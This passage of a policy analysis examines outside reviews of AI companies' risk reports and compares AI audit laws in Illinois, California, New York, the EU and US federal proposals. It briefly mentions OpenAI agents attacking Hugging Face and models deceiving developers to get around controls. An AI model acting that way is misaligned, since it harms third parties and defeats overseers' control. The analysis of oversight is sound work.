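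The safety argument is a serious reason to keep the evidence from competitors, since describing a few techniques that had doubled a company's rate of progress could well help its rivals do the same. It doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everyone. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he then asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. His request is hard to refuse on the grounds McCandlish gave, unless the company believes the committee would leak the report.

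### What the reviewers agreed to leave out

An outside review can also be incomplete because of its terms. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR describes it in its research list as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. A full account would also have to cover the people involved, including who at OpenAI approved the test environment and how staff responded once something had gone wrong, so a review of the agents' conduct is not a verdict on the company's. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) records that separate outside testing of companies' internal monitoring found weaknesses.

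METR's industry assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, had a less visible limit in that a company could withdraw without any announcement. METR names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the participants. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which of their non-public evidence it used in the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

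Four companies appear in the published report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had no further redacted information from the participating companies that was important to its conclusions. That statement would not cover a company that had withdrawn, because it would no longer be a participant. In future, METR could make this clear by announcing how many companies had joined before the work began.

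### Willing companies and a single reviewer

Access to confidential material affected METR's conclusions. The private version of the August report revealed doubts that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and the unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration. Access sometimes helped the company too. In the pilot review, METR relied on redacted information to extend its verdict to Opus 4.1.

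However, Anthropic chose to invite METR's review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request outside reviews of its risk reports, had not requested one of the August report, according to thezvi. A company with more to hide might never have invited a reviewer, so these cases are a poor guide to the accuracy of other companies' reports. If Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration even though the company was about to show an outsider the private version, reports that no outsider will check could easily be worse.

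The other difficulty is that METR did nearly all of this work. In its reviews of the pilot report, the Opus 4.6 report and both sections on automated R&D, it criticised the company's reasoning but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, but a reviewer that was too easily reassured, or that worried about losing its access, would have reached the same four verdicts. METR disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

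A second evaluator could help distinguish these explanations. It could read METR's 100-page report under the same confidentiality terms, look at the underlying data and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions. Anthropic's rivals would learn almost nothing from that, and the public would no longer have to rely on METR's judgement alone.

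## What the law requires of self-reports and outside audits

METR could compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report because Anthropic let it. A law could require companies to give auditors this kind of access, but most AI laws so far regulate what developers report about themselves and leave outside audits optional. Illinois is the main exception. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year.

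The table compares the main regimes as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Regime | Who must report | Who may audit | Auditor's access | What becomes public | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No audit required | No guaranteed access | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
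| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No audit required | No guaranteed access | Safety framework and model reports | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California | A competent third party that the developer chooses and has no financial interest in | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Summary and redacted audit report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
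| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | Auditors, about their own methods and interests | Registered auditors from 2029 | Whatever the auditee agrees to | Details of the auditors, but not their audit reports | Auditors can lose their designation or registration |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission or its experts, and independent evaluators under the Code | The Commission can demand documents and access to models | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
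| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | An external auditor | No legal right | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |

### What developers must say about themselves

The three states' reporting duties are similar. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes its full duties on a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon.

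The developer writes this framework itself, so a developer with an undemanding framework can comply easily. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are useful because outside checks mostly miss the period before a model's release, but they are still self-reports.

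Illinois developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would therefore probably be reportable only if a model had deceived its developer to get around its controls and this had materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to judge whether that had happened.

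The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to disclose what their monitors find. It does less to expose violations the monitors miss, because a company that honestly reports a reasonable but incomplete search has probably broken no rule.

### The Illinois audit

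From 2028, an outside auditor must check each large developer's compliance with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, model reports and misleading statements. The audit report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The 72-hour rule for reporting incidents is in a different part, so the auditor need not check whether the company followed it. The Act also does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is strict enough.

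The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, along with other necessary materials. The text does not mention interviewing staff or querying models, so an auditor would have to argue that either was necessary. The company can require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. AVERI supported the bill, but its head of operations, Carly Tryens, argues that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them, according to MINT Research.

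The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It can make the same redactions when the state requests the report. The Act gives the state no clear right to unredacted copies, though the drafters evidently thought it might obtain some, since another clause exempts any it holds from freedom-of-information requests.

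The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which the audit requirement applies, and about the same as the starting price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderate-assurance audit. A company might therefore save little by obeying the law instead of paying its first fine, although bad publicity and a higher second fine would also deter it from breaking the law.

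A thorough audit could also cost the company money, because the state can fine it for breaking its own framework and the report would document any breach. The company chooses its auditor. The Act bars payments that depend on the audit's result, but it does not bar a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

### California's rules for auditors

California approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require any AI developer to hire one. The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider each organization's technical skill, independence and management of conflicts of interest. It must also set procedures for suspending organizations for reasons such as misleading audit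 reports or poor cybersecurity.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, but the law expressly says that developers need not use a designated organisation. Their main incentive to use one may be that, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards as evidence, though not conclusive evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some claims. That would have encouraged more audits but also made a lenient certificate far more valuable.

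The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law. Auditors may not examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the auditee in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the work being audited. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for a year after the audit, but the final law does not.

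AB 1405 requires auditors to list matters within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their access or evidence. These disclosures would help a reader interpret a clean result. But the law only requires auditors to give the report to the auditee, so the public may never see them.

### Europe and Washington

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate developers of general-purpose models directly. The Commission can request documents, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use them.

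Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to have independent evaluators test their riskier models. They can avoid this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators' access depends partly on what counts as "appropriate". Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's own duties apply whether or not a company signs.

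Providers of most systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring software, can assess their own compliance without an outside body. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that hired an undemanding auditor would face no penalty under the accord, though a false public claim about the audit might break consumer protection law.

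The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. It would require annual compliance audits of developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion in that time would need audits under the bill but not in Illinois. For the largest developers, federally licensed verifiers would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, which auditors in Illinois do not have to do.

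According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the bill would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting instead of a patchwork. Illinois's Act lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's own, but only if the state accepts that the federal incident reporting and audit rules are at least substantially equivalent.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending, with no action since its referral to committees on 23 July. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January. Sponsors from both parties could reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what Congress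 will do about AI and that states may move faster.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has had compulsory audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results, including an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

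impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. The employer must publish that figure, but Local Law 144 does not require it to stop using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the notices that the law requires for job applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers therefore could not tell whether an employer without a posted report was breaking the law or had no tool that the law covers.

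Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above the 80% benchmark. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot distinguish between these explanations without knowing which employers posted no audit and why.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Applicants may not know that software rejected them, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about such tools did not reach the right place.

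Illinois has avoided part of this problem. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that file. If a company on the list posts no audit after the duty begins, anyone can see that the audit is missing. A company could still fail to file, and outsiders cannot easily measure the computing power it used for training, but there are few AI developers of this size to check.

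### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor has a right to access relevant data and premises. It cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and it must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months. Companies must publish the reports, with limited redactions, and explain how they will respond to any criticisms.

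The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms wrote most of them, and many of the overall opinions were negative. This is encouraging because it shows that auditors will sometimes criticise the companies that hired them. But a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so readers must check the individual findings to tell a minor lapse from a serious one.

Some duties are also easier to check than others. An auditor can easily tell whether a platform has published a contact address for users, but it is much harder to tell whether the platform has properly assessed its effects on elections, because there is no agreed measure. Auditors may then judge whether the company followed a sensible process, which is weaker evidence of whether the risk fell. Auditors of frontier AI will have the same difficulty with frameworks for risks that have not yet materialised.

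The DSA supplements company-appointed auditors with outside researchers. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to ask a national regulator for access to platforms' internal data to study risks to society. They choose the question and must make their results public. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens security or trade secrets, but cannot simply refuse it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which another part of the law covers. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to study general-purpose models.

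### The case for and against compulsory audits

Supporters argue that compulsory audits set a minimum standard for companies that would never invite an evaluator. A legal duty also creates steady demand for audits, which gives firms a reason to train auditors and develop methods. At a July 2025 California hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI auditors to the accountants who make companies' financial statements credible, according to an automated summary by Citizen Portal.

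The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill was premature. It warned that without objective standards for judging auditors, a register would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. Businesses that might have to pay for audits have an interest in delay, but the point about standards is sound. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards or practices exist for frontier AI.

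New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but leaves basic questions unsettled. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and that auditors had trouble getting data. A clearer law would have helped, but waiting for perfect standards would not have, because auditors learn much of their method by doing audits.

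False assurance is the more serious danger. Suppose a compulsory AI audit were as lenient as Gujarat's pollution audits under the old system, and gave a clean report 95% of the time when there was no breach. A clean report should then lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a breach only from 20% to about 15%. A reader who mistook this audit for the stricter outside check in the earlier example would lower the estimate to 7%, about half what it should be.

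### Checking the auditors

One remedy is a public body that oversees auditors. Manheim and colleagues propose a standards board that would keep updating audit methods as AI changes, because fixed standards could soon become outdated and give false comfort. Raji and colleagues favour an oversight board that would accredit auditors and help them get access.

The new state laws do only part of this. Illinois does not license auditors. California will have a register, but registration is not an endorsement. Accountants who follow their profession's own standards are exempt from many of the independence rules. The state can investigate an auditor after a complaint, but the law does not require routine inspections. Customers who want a clean report are unlikely to complain about a lenient auditor, much as New York's job applicants seldom complained about software they could not see. Repeating a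 random sample of each auditor's work, as the Gujarat study did, would be a better test.

The FRONTIER Act bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Leniency would then harm the verifier as well as the public. The rule might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

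### Protection for people who test or talk

Illinois bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the Act. The protection covers reports to the state, a federal authority, their managers or colleagues with power to investigate, but not to the outside auditor. Other whistleblower laws may protect those reports. Still, the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals was partly about what staff had told outside organisations, and adding the auditor to the Act's list would be an easy improvement.

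When researchers test a company's models without an invitation, the company can suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of use, even if they are trying to show that its safeguards fail. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing vulnerabilities, and not to suspend their accounts.

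Outside auditors have limited legal protection in the US. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

A safe harbour would need limits, because someone trying to obtain weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal when they suspend an account. Independent vetting protects researchers better, because a company that judges its own appeals could still treat an embarrassing test as misuse.
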